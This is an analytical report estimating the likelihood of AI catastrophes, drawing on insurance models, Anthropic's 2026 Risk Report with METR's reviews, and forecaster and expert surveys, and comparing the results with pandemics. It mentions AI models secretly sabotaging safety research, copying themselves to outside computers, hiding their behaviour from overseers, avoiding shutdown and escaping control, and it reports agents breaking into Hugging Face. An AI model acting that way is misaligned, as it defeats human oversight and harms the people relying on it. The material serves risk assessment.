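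The nuclear industry's record with such estimates is mixed. In 1975, the first full assessment of American reactors, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 years in total and five cores had melted, or one per 3,000 years. Rasmussen's team studied only two American designs, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But three of the five meltdowns happened at Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors at once. Reactor engineers at least had measured failure rates for pumps and valves. An assessor of AI has to guess most of the numbers, so a risk tree can look more precise than it is.

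### Scenarios that insurers can price

Every tree leaves out the accidents that nobody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but never back. Waiting to learn of every danger from history would take too long, so the paper proposes deliberately imagining more of them.

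One approach to estimating losses from AI accidents is modeled on an exercise that American insurers already carry out for terrorism. Under a federal insurance program, the government sends insurers a hypothetical attack scenario and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries it about 10 kilometers northeast. No such attack has ever happened, but insurers can look up which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

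Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI repeatedly. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Experienced underwriters, who set the terms of insurance, estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost, taking account of any real events in the meantime. The team combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and then writes another story. The writers and underwriters should work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how likely it is. The method covers both accidents and misuse, though the paper's AI example, a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway, is misuse.

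To turn the estimates into a total, they use a *compound Poisson process*, a standard model in insurance. The total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*), or Σ*Z*ᵢ for short.

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from the *i*th one. Catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate λ, so the average total loss is λ*t* times the average loss per catastrophe. Each kind of catastrophe can have its own rate and losses, and the totals can be added if the categories don't overlap.

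Here are three invented AI accidents, with a fixed loss for each to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Accident | Rate per year | Loss each time | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty model update stops work at thousands of companies | 0.05 | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| An AI system running a power grid destroys transformers across a region | 0.005 | $500 billion | $2.5 billion |
| An AI system escapes control and wrecks computers and equipment worldwide | 0.0005 | $10 trillion | $5 billion |
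| Total | 0.0555 | – | $8.5 billion |

Suppose that in the first 20 years the faulty update happens once and the other two accidents don't happen. An analyst who used only history would estimate an average loss of $1 billion a year, less than an eighth of the true figure. The chance of 20 years without either of the larger accidents is e^(−0.0055 × 20), or about 90%, so an underestimate would be likely.

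An estimate based on history can also be too high. If the worst accident happened in those 20 years, which has a 1% chance, the same analyst would estimate losses of at least $500 billion a year. The errors cancel out across all possible histories, but in most of them the risk looks too small. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term, the *Lucretius problem*, for the underlying mistake of assuming that the worst event we know of is the worst that can happen.

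Writing scenarios fixes only part of this. If a fourth accident that nobody has imagined would also cost $10 trillion and has a rate of 0.001 a year, the true average annual loss is $18.5 billion, and the three scenarios capture less than half of it. The total also depends most on the rate of the worst accident in the table, which is the number underwriters know least about. If the true rate is ten times their estimate, the total for the three scenarios rises from $8.5 billion to $53.5 billion.

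The terrorism exercise avoids this difficulty because it mainly involves estimating losses. Adding a probability is much harder because the chance of a bomb on that exact corner at that hour is practically zero. The scenario therefore has to represent a range of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide how wide that range is. Two scenarios about power grids may also overlap, so that the same danger is counted twice. The model also assumes that the average loss per catastrophe is finite. Real losses do have a maximum, but Corral's work on epidemics showed that the average can depend strongly on the maximum an analyst chooses.

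### One defect, thousands of claims

Shared faults matter particularly to insurers because they can cause many companies to make claims in the same year. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss from AI, the expected total is $1 billion a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 companies will make a claim in a typical year, and the total will almost always be between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion. If all the losses come from one defect in a model that every company uses, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 on average, and $100 billion in claims in the other year. The expected total is still $1 billion a year, but an insurer that had set aside $2 billion would go bankrupt in the year the defect caused losses.

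Insurers use the term *accumulation risk* for the possibility that a single event causes losses on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues consider it a serious problem for AI because most deployments rely on the same three model providers. They want insurers to track their exposure to each provider and to commission catastrophe models for AI, like the ones they use for hurricanes. Most of the exposure is now "silent", meaning that it falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

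Past claims won't help insurers much in setting prices. By one estimate, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a claims record describes systems that companies have already replaced. One proposal is to use tests of an agent's performance instead, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins.

Direct damage may be only a small part of the total loss. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if it set off a slowdown. Insurers could worsen the slowdown by suddenly withdrawing cover. Their withdrawal of terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001 delayed construction projects and grounded aircraft. The warning describes a bad case without giving its probability, and it covers both accidents and misuse.

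They believe that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. That is far too little for a loss in the trillions, so they propose other arrangements for the most extreme losses. AI developers could form a mutual, a company in which they insure one another. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay good interest but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. Governments could cover losses above a set amount, and special liability laws could settle in advance who pays.

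Many of the contributors work for companies that would gain business from a market for AI insurance. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for the insurers Generali and QBE or the insurance broker Aon. But insurers also lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover, so they have a better reason than most to estimate it accurately. None of the proposed arrangements would compensate anyone for a global catastrophe, since the insurers, investors and governments would be among the victims.

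### What developers conclude about their own models

AI companies have the best access to evidence about the newest models, but they also have an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one used only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low".

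In February, Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". A later Anthropic assessment kept the "very low" rating but put the risk higher than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company then raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic reached the rating with a chain of its own. It listed eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model that secretly sabotages safety research or copies itself to outside computers. It then divided the possible misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that affect a model's behavior broadly, and unknown problems that appear only in particular contexts. For each, the risk is

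probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic estimated the terms in words instead of numbers. For example, it considered unknown, broad and severe misalignment very unlikely, but thought safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if such misalignment existed. Its reasoning led to an overall estimate of "very low", but it chose "low" to allow for uncertainty.

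The weakest claim is the first, that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. Several later claims rely on it, because a lack of evidence for misalignment is reassuring only if misalignment would leave evidence. If the first claim is wrong, many of the others fail too, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the argument is open to what engineers call a common-cause failure.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Mowshowitz accepted the "low" rating but not all of the reasoning behind it. He pointed out that the company was late to discover its models' break-ins, which casts doubt on its ability to catch subtler behavior. He also objected that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out the rest, since the company chose the list and then prepared for what was on it. Pathways missing from the list are examples of the unimagined events that Carpenter and colleagues described.

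The rating excludes honest mistakes and careless code, so it would not cover a disaster that an AI system caused through simple error, even though that would be an AI accident. It does include misalignment that someone engineered on purpose, which is misuse. A rating such as "low" also has no return period, so it cannot be compared with a yearly chance of 2% for a pandemic.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, thought the evidence was far from enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher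 risk if there were one. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block or redact it but removed nothing.

In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and based its conclusion partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. By the rule of three, a few weeks without a major incident are only weak evidence that such incidents are rare.

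Outside reviewers also depend on what a company lets them publish. In November, METR examined the risk that AI might speed up AI research, which could lead to accidents or misuse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had mattered most to METR, so readers cannot check much of the argument. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers' work.

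METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more for tail risk than the agreement itself, because a limit on what models can do lasts only until someone trains a more capable model, while good safeguards might keep working as models improve.

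## What probabilities do forecasters and experts give?

Anthropic gives no number for its rating of "low". The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, collects numerical forecasts. Its newest forecasts come from a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about two sizes of AI disaster. Both questions cover deliberate harm as well as accidents.

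*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines the smaller disaster as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event before the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If it does happen, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that it comes by 2035 at 50%, and by 2031 at 25%. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031, though medians from separate questions can't strictly be multiplied. The 50-death threshold is low enough that either of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes would have met it, if a program with fixed rules counted as AI.

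Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon. The infrastructure errors and transport accidents would count as AI accidents, while most cyberattacks would be misuse. Nobody can divide the 62% between accidents and misuse, but the forecasters clearly weren't thinking mainly of terrorists.

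The larger disaster is an AI-related global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
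| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel judged the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action first.

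An expert's overall figure should lie somewhere between the two rows, depending on how likely they think rapid progress is. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and that 28% would say it had been slow. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these figures as probabilities. It later corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*, because a forecast of how the panel will vote isn't the probability that progress will be rapid or slow.

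The institute also asked about a global catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts that at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. When AI's share of the total risk is calculated separately for each expert, the median share is about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help counts toward AI's share, so a large share doesn't necessarily mean that AI accidents are more likely than pandemics.

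Wave 9 closed about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so none of the answers reflect it. The two questions also have very different thresholds, 50 deaths and about 830 million, and COVID-19's death toll falls between them.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT and University of Queensland survey of 272 experts, has a threshold inside that gap, at one million deaths. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming no new safeguards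 and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | What it covers | Catastrophic by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Accidents and misuse | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | Mainly accidents | About 17% | 9% |

These figures are far higher than the panel's 0.08% to 1% for the same year, but they aren't probabilities of a million deaths, because a loss of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy also counts as catastrophic. An expert could therefore give 20% while thinking a million deaths almost impossible. Saeri and colleagues raised the monetary threshold from the $10 billion used in a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

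The method probably inflates the estimates too. They are means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialize in a danger may be unusually worried by it. Some had also volunteered for the study. They had to divide 100 points among five boxes, which makes it natural to put a few in each. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports at least a 5% chance of catastrophe for all 24 risks, even with safeguards. These risks include exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people, and it is hard to see how either would cause a catastrophe by 2030.

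Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters and that they disagreed most about the most extreme harm. They also warn against combining the separate risks to conclude that one of them is almost certain to occur. The comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the probabilities themselves. The experts rated misalignment, in which no person intends the harm, only slightly below deliberate attacks.

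### The tournament of 2022

The most often quoted forecasts are older and come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

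The institute could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts and award prizes, so it used *reciprocal scoring* for distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, earning better scores for closer predictions. The method assumes that someone who judges other careful people's views well may also judge the question well. Researchers have some evidence for this on short-range questions but none yet on long-range ones.

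These median forecasts for 2100 come mostly from Hadshar and from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Catastrophe means the same as in Wave 9, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The experts in each row specialize in that danger.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
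| AI (accidents and misuse) | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | – | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The AI experts thought a catastrophe caused by AI was more than five times as likely as the superforecasters did. The ratio was larger for earlier dates, with the experts giving a 5% chance by 2050 and 0.35% by 2030, and the superforecasters 0.73% and 0.01%. The groups almost agreed on the risk from natural pathogens. Both thought AI was a more likely cause of catastrophe than natural pathogens, by about 2 to 1 for the superforecasters and 14 to 1 for the experts.

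Those margins depend on the pathogen figures as much as on the AI ones, and the pathogen figures are weak. The institute feared that discussing catastrophic pandemics might inspire someone to cause one, so it left them out of the main tournament and asked about them in a separate survey, where participants did not debate or give written reasons. Only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final version.

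The teams also debated a smaller pandemic, one that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of this by 2100 at 3.63% for a natural pathogen and 4% for an engineered one, while experts gave 8.14% and 10.25%. Most teams thought history implied a yearly chance of about 0.3% for natural pandemics of this size, or 20% to 24% by 2100, but they cut that heavily because of modern medicine. Insurance-style simulations by Madhav and colleagues already allow for countermeasures, yet they put the yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with at least 100 million deaths at 0.6%. That amounts to 37% over the same 78 years, about ten times the superforecasters' figure for a slightly smaller natural pandemic. If the simulations are closer to the truth, the tournament overstates the risk from AI relative to the risk from pandemics.

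The 2022 AI experts' 12% is also higher than the 10% that the 2026 panel gave for rapid progress. The two groups were recruited differently, so the gap probably doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

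Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of debate, despite financial incentives to be persuasive. The format may be partly responsible. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants recalled waiting a week or more for replies from teammates they knew only by username. One had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic question and forgotten the details by the time feedback came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

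The institute also found that people who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't explain that pattern, so part of the disagreement about AI may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a much smaller group of 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks on reading, written discussion and video calls. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The question covered both accidents and misuse.

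In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The institute picked participants because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested some of the worried ones. The project can show why such people disagree, but the size of the gaps is not a finding about expert opinion.

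The disagreement persisted even though the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Both groups expected powerful AI. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%.

They also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The skeptics cared most about real demonstrations of such abilities. The Hugging Face attack partly fits, though the agents there weren't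 resisting shutdown. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so the same evidence often wouldn't change both groups' views.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Very bad outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or human well-being. So the skeptics placed most of the risk after 2100, and a question that only covers the years to 2100 understates their concern about AI. Many of them called their own figures worryingly high.

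Part of the underlying disagreement was over the choice of reference class. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed human arrival on most continents. Freitas-Groff's estimates showed how much the probability depends on this choice. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

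One reader replied that if an argument doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, that strongly suggests it isn't good enough. This reply has some merit, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. But the institute had chosen the skeptics for their skepticism, and their good records came mostly from questions about the next year or two.

### How accurate were they?

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. Three of the questions were about how well language models would score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, which it did in July 2025.

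| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. It therefore doesn't support placing more trust in the experts' 12%, even though they were right about AI. Experts were too optimistic about climate technology, for instance. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.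 The experts' higher numbers for AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting technology to move fast, which happened to be right in that case.

The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and views on long-range risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was about as worried as the rest. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to assume the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a reason to use medians, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

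People with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other people's answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this score gave a 1.82% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 3%. But that group of experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring also came entirely from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed their forecasts with each other for years.

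By their own reasoning, the superforecasters should still have raised their estimates in response to faster progress. After the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. Their median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters on the newer panel now think such a future is likely. In the spring of 2026, they gave a median 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median date of 2047 if that happens. The definitions aren't identical, but together the answers suggest that the superforecasters' own views implied a risk a few times higher than the tournament's 0.38%. That would still be below the experts' original 3%.

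The newer panel has at least raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who took part both in 2025 and nine months later. Their forecasts may still be a little behind. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would be those that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

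### Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasting panels are small and hand-picked, so several groups have surveyed large numbers of AI researchers. In the latest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately did not ask for probabilities. They argue that asking researchers for the odds of doom treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024, they instead asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

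Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use (called misuse here), at 10.6%. Misinformation and lost jobs were also common answers. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

That 3% is a share of researchers, not their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher could believe there is a 5% chance of human extinction this century and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The result shows that existential risk wasn't most researchers' main concern in 2024, but it doesn't contradict the surveys that ask for probabilities.

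The best-known of those surveys is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who in 2023 questioned 2,778 people with papers in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked three random groups different versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Version of the question | What it covers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | Accidents and misuse | 5% |
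| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | Loss of control only | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Accidents and misuse | 5% |

The loss-of-control version is a rare forecast that comes close to isolating accidents. However, its median is higher than that of the broader question, which includes loss of control and so should have at least as high a probability. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control brought a vivid danger to mind. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that, on a separate question, 2,704 people gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from human-level AI a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

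Some researchers reject such surveys entirely. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. If many skeptics also declined, the survey's risk estimates would be too high.

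Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that its median of 5% can't be the result of worried people being more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of superhuman AI gave the same median. This is a good reply to that objection, but a weaker one to the objection that the questions themselves suggest a number, because people who have never thought about a subject are the easiest to influence.

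Grace also criticizes the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the questionnaire. They got 4,260 usable answers from 99,516 invitations, which is about 4%.

Grace concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much is for a future in which people survive without power. The 5% therefore can't be used to estimate a death toll.

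### Five percent or one in 15 million

Estimates of these risks can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

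Asking for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers between 0 and 100, and many may write 5% to mean "possible but unlikely". If so, some of the experts' figures could also be far too high. A critic of the tournament asked whether the experts would have answered 1 in 50,000 instead of a few percent if the institute had asked differently.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there. He expected it to be smaller for experts, most of whom already had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to handling probabilities. The institute didn't test either group. His expectation is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

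Grace defends the researchers' 5% with more specific arguments. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which can't be a rounded version of a tiny fraction. And respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, although further thought should have lowered the numbers if they were only a product of the format.

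The lower answer isn't clearly better, because lightning deaths are also an anchor and pull people toward very small numbers. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from disasters that humans don't cause, such as asteroids, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million covered extinction from every cause, yet it was about 650 times smaller.

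## At what size of disaster do AI accidents overtake pandemics?

A disaster on COVID-19's scale is roughly 4 to 30 times more likely to come from a pandemic than from AI. If AI experts' forecasts are about right, the two become equally likely somewhere above 100 million deaths. These results come from comparing historical and simulated pandemics with a panel's opinions about AI, and are an illustration rather than a published estimate. The AI estimates also include misuse, because the panel gave no separate figure for accidents.

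### The pandemic curve

Based on return periods from Marani and colleagues, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 is 1.7%, and the chance of one like the 1918 influenza is 0.25%. They estimate COVID-19's intensity at 2.5 million deaths a year, or about 10 million over four years. On the death toll they used, the 1918 influenza killed about 1.8% of humanity, equivalent to nearly 150 million people today.

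A global catastrophe is larger than either, so the curve has to stretch. Killing 10% of humanity over five years means 20 deaths per 1,000 people per year, about 3.5 times the intensity of 1918. With a tail exponent of 0.71, the chance falls by a factor of 3.5^0.71, or 2.4, to about 0.1% a year. Over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 that makes

1 − (1 − 0.001)^74 ≈ 7%.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones, which add up to 1.8%. The historical record contains only natural epidemics, so it is fairer to compare the 7% with the 1%.

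Part of this gap comes from how long a pandemic lasts. An epidemic with an intensity of 20 would kill less than a tenth of humanity if it ended in under five years. To kill a tenth within two years, it would need an intensity of 50, and the chance of that by 2100 is about 4%. The chance of an epidemic killing a tenth within one year is 2.4%. The 7% is therefore close to the highest probability this curve can give.

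Medicine probably explains much of the rest, since the tournament's teams allowed for modern treatments and the historical curve doesn't. The simulations by Madhav and colleagues, extended to pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, give a probability of about 0.005% a year, or 0.4% by 2100, so the superforecasters' 1% lies between the two curves. There is no good way to choose between the curves at this size, so the comparison below uses both.

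### The AI curve

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance of AI disasters of two sizes. It gave a 62% chance of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, about 24.5 years after the survey. The yearly chance *p* therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)^24.5 = 0.38, which gives 3.9%. For a global catastrophe by 2050, the panel gave a 1% chance with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress, which work out at 0.04% and 0.2% a year.

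No published forecast seems to cover an AI disaster that kills millions but falls short of a global catastrophe. The survey by Saeri and colleagues comes closest, because its worst level of harm starts at a million deaths. Its 9% to 17% chance of that level of harm from misalignment by 2030 would be about 2% to 4% a year, which is at least as high as the 1.7% annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. But that level also includes financial losses without any deaths, so these figures can't be used as rates for a COVID-scale accident.

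A rough substitute is a straight line between the panel's two points on logarithmic axes. Counting each tenfold increase in deaths as one step, 830 million deaths is 7.2 steps from 50, and 10 million is 5.3 steps from 50. With slow progress, the chance falls by a factor of 94 over the 7.2 steps, or 1.88 per step, so at 10 million deaths it is 3.9% / 1.88^5.3, or 0.14%. With rapid progress, it falls by a factor of only 1.5 per step and is 0.45% at 10 million.

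| Deaths, at least | Pandemics, historical record | Pandemics, simulations | AI, slow progress | AI, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (for AI, or $100 billion in damage) | – | – | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 10 million (about COVID-19's scale) | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.14% | 0.45% |
| 150 million (the 1918 influenza, scaled to today) | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| 830 million (a tenth of humanity) | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

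All the figures are yearly chances, and the AI columns cover accidents and misuse together.

The conclusion that pandemics are more likely than AI disasters at COVID-19's scale doesn't depend on the straight line. AI disasters with at least 10 million deaths are a subset of those that meet the panel's lower threshold, so they can't be more likely. To match the historical rate of pandemics, 44% of the AI disasters that meet that threshold (1.7 divided by 3.9) would have to kill at least 10 million people. The panel mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and it is hard to believe that nearly half of those would be so deadly. In the simulations, a pandemic with 10 million deaths is slightly more likely than an AI disaster with 50 deaths.

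### Where the curves cross

The AI lines fall more slowly than the pandemic curves, so most of the combinations cross at some point.

| AI forecast | AI overtakes the historical pandemic curve at | AI overtakes the simulated pandemic curve at |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | About 120 million deaths | About 140 million |
| Rapid progress, if half the risk is misuse | Nearly 800 million | About 190 million |
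| Slow progress | No crossing up to 830 million | About 280 million |

Removing misuse makes a large difference on the historical curve because the AI and pandemic lines are nearly parallel there. The one-half share attributed to misuse is invented, and the true share might be larger or smaller. It might also change with the size of the disaster, since a terrorist with a pathogen and an AI system that escapes control have different limits.

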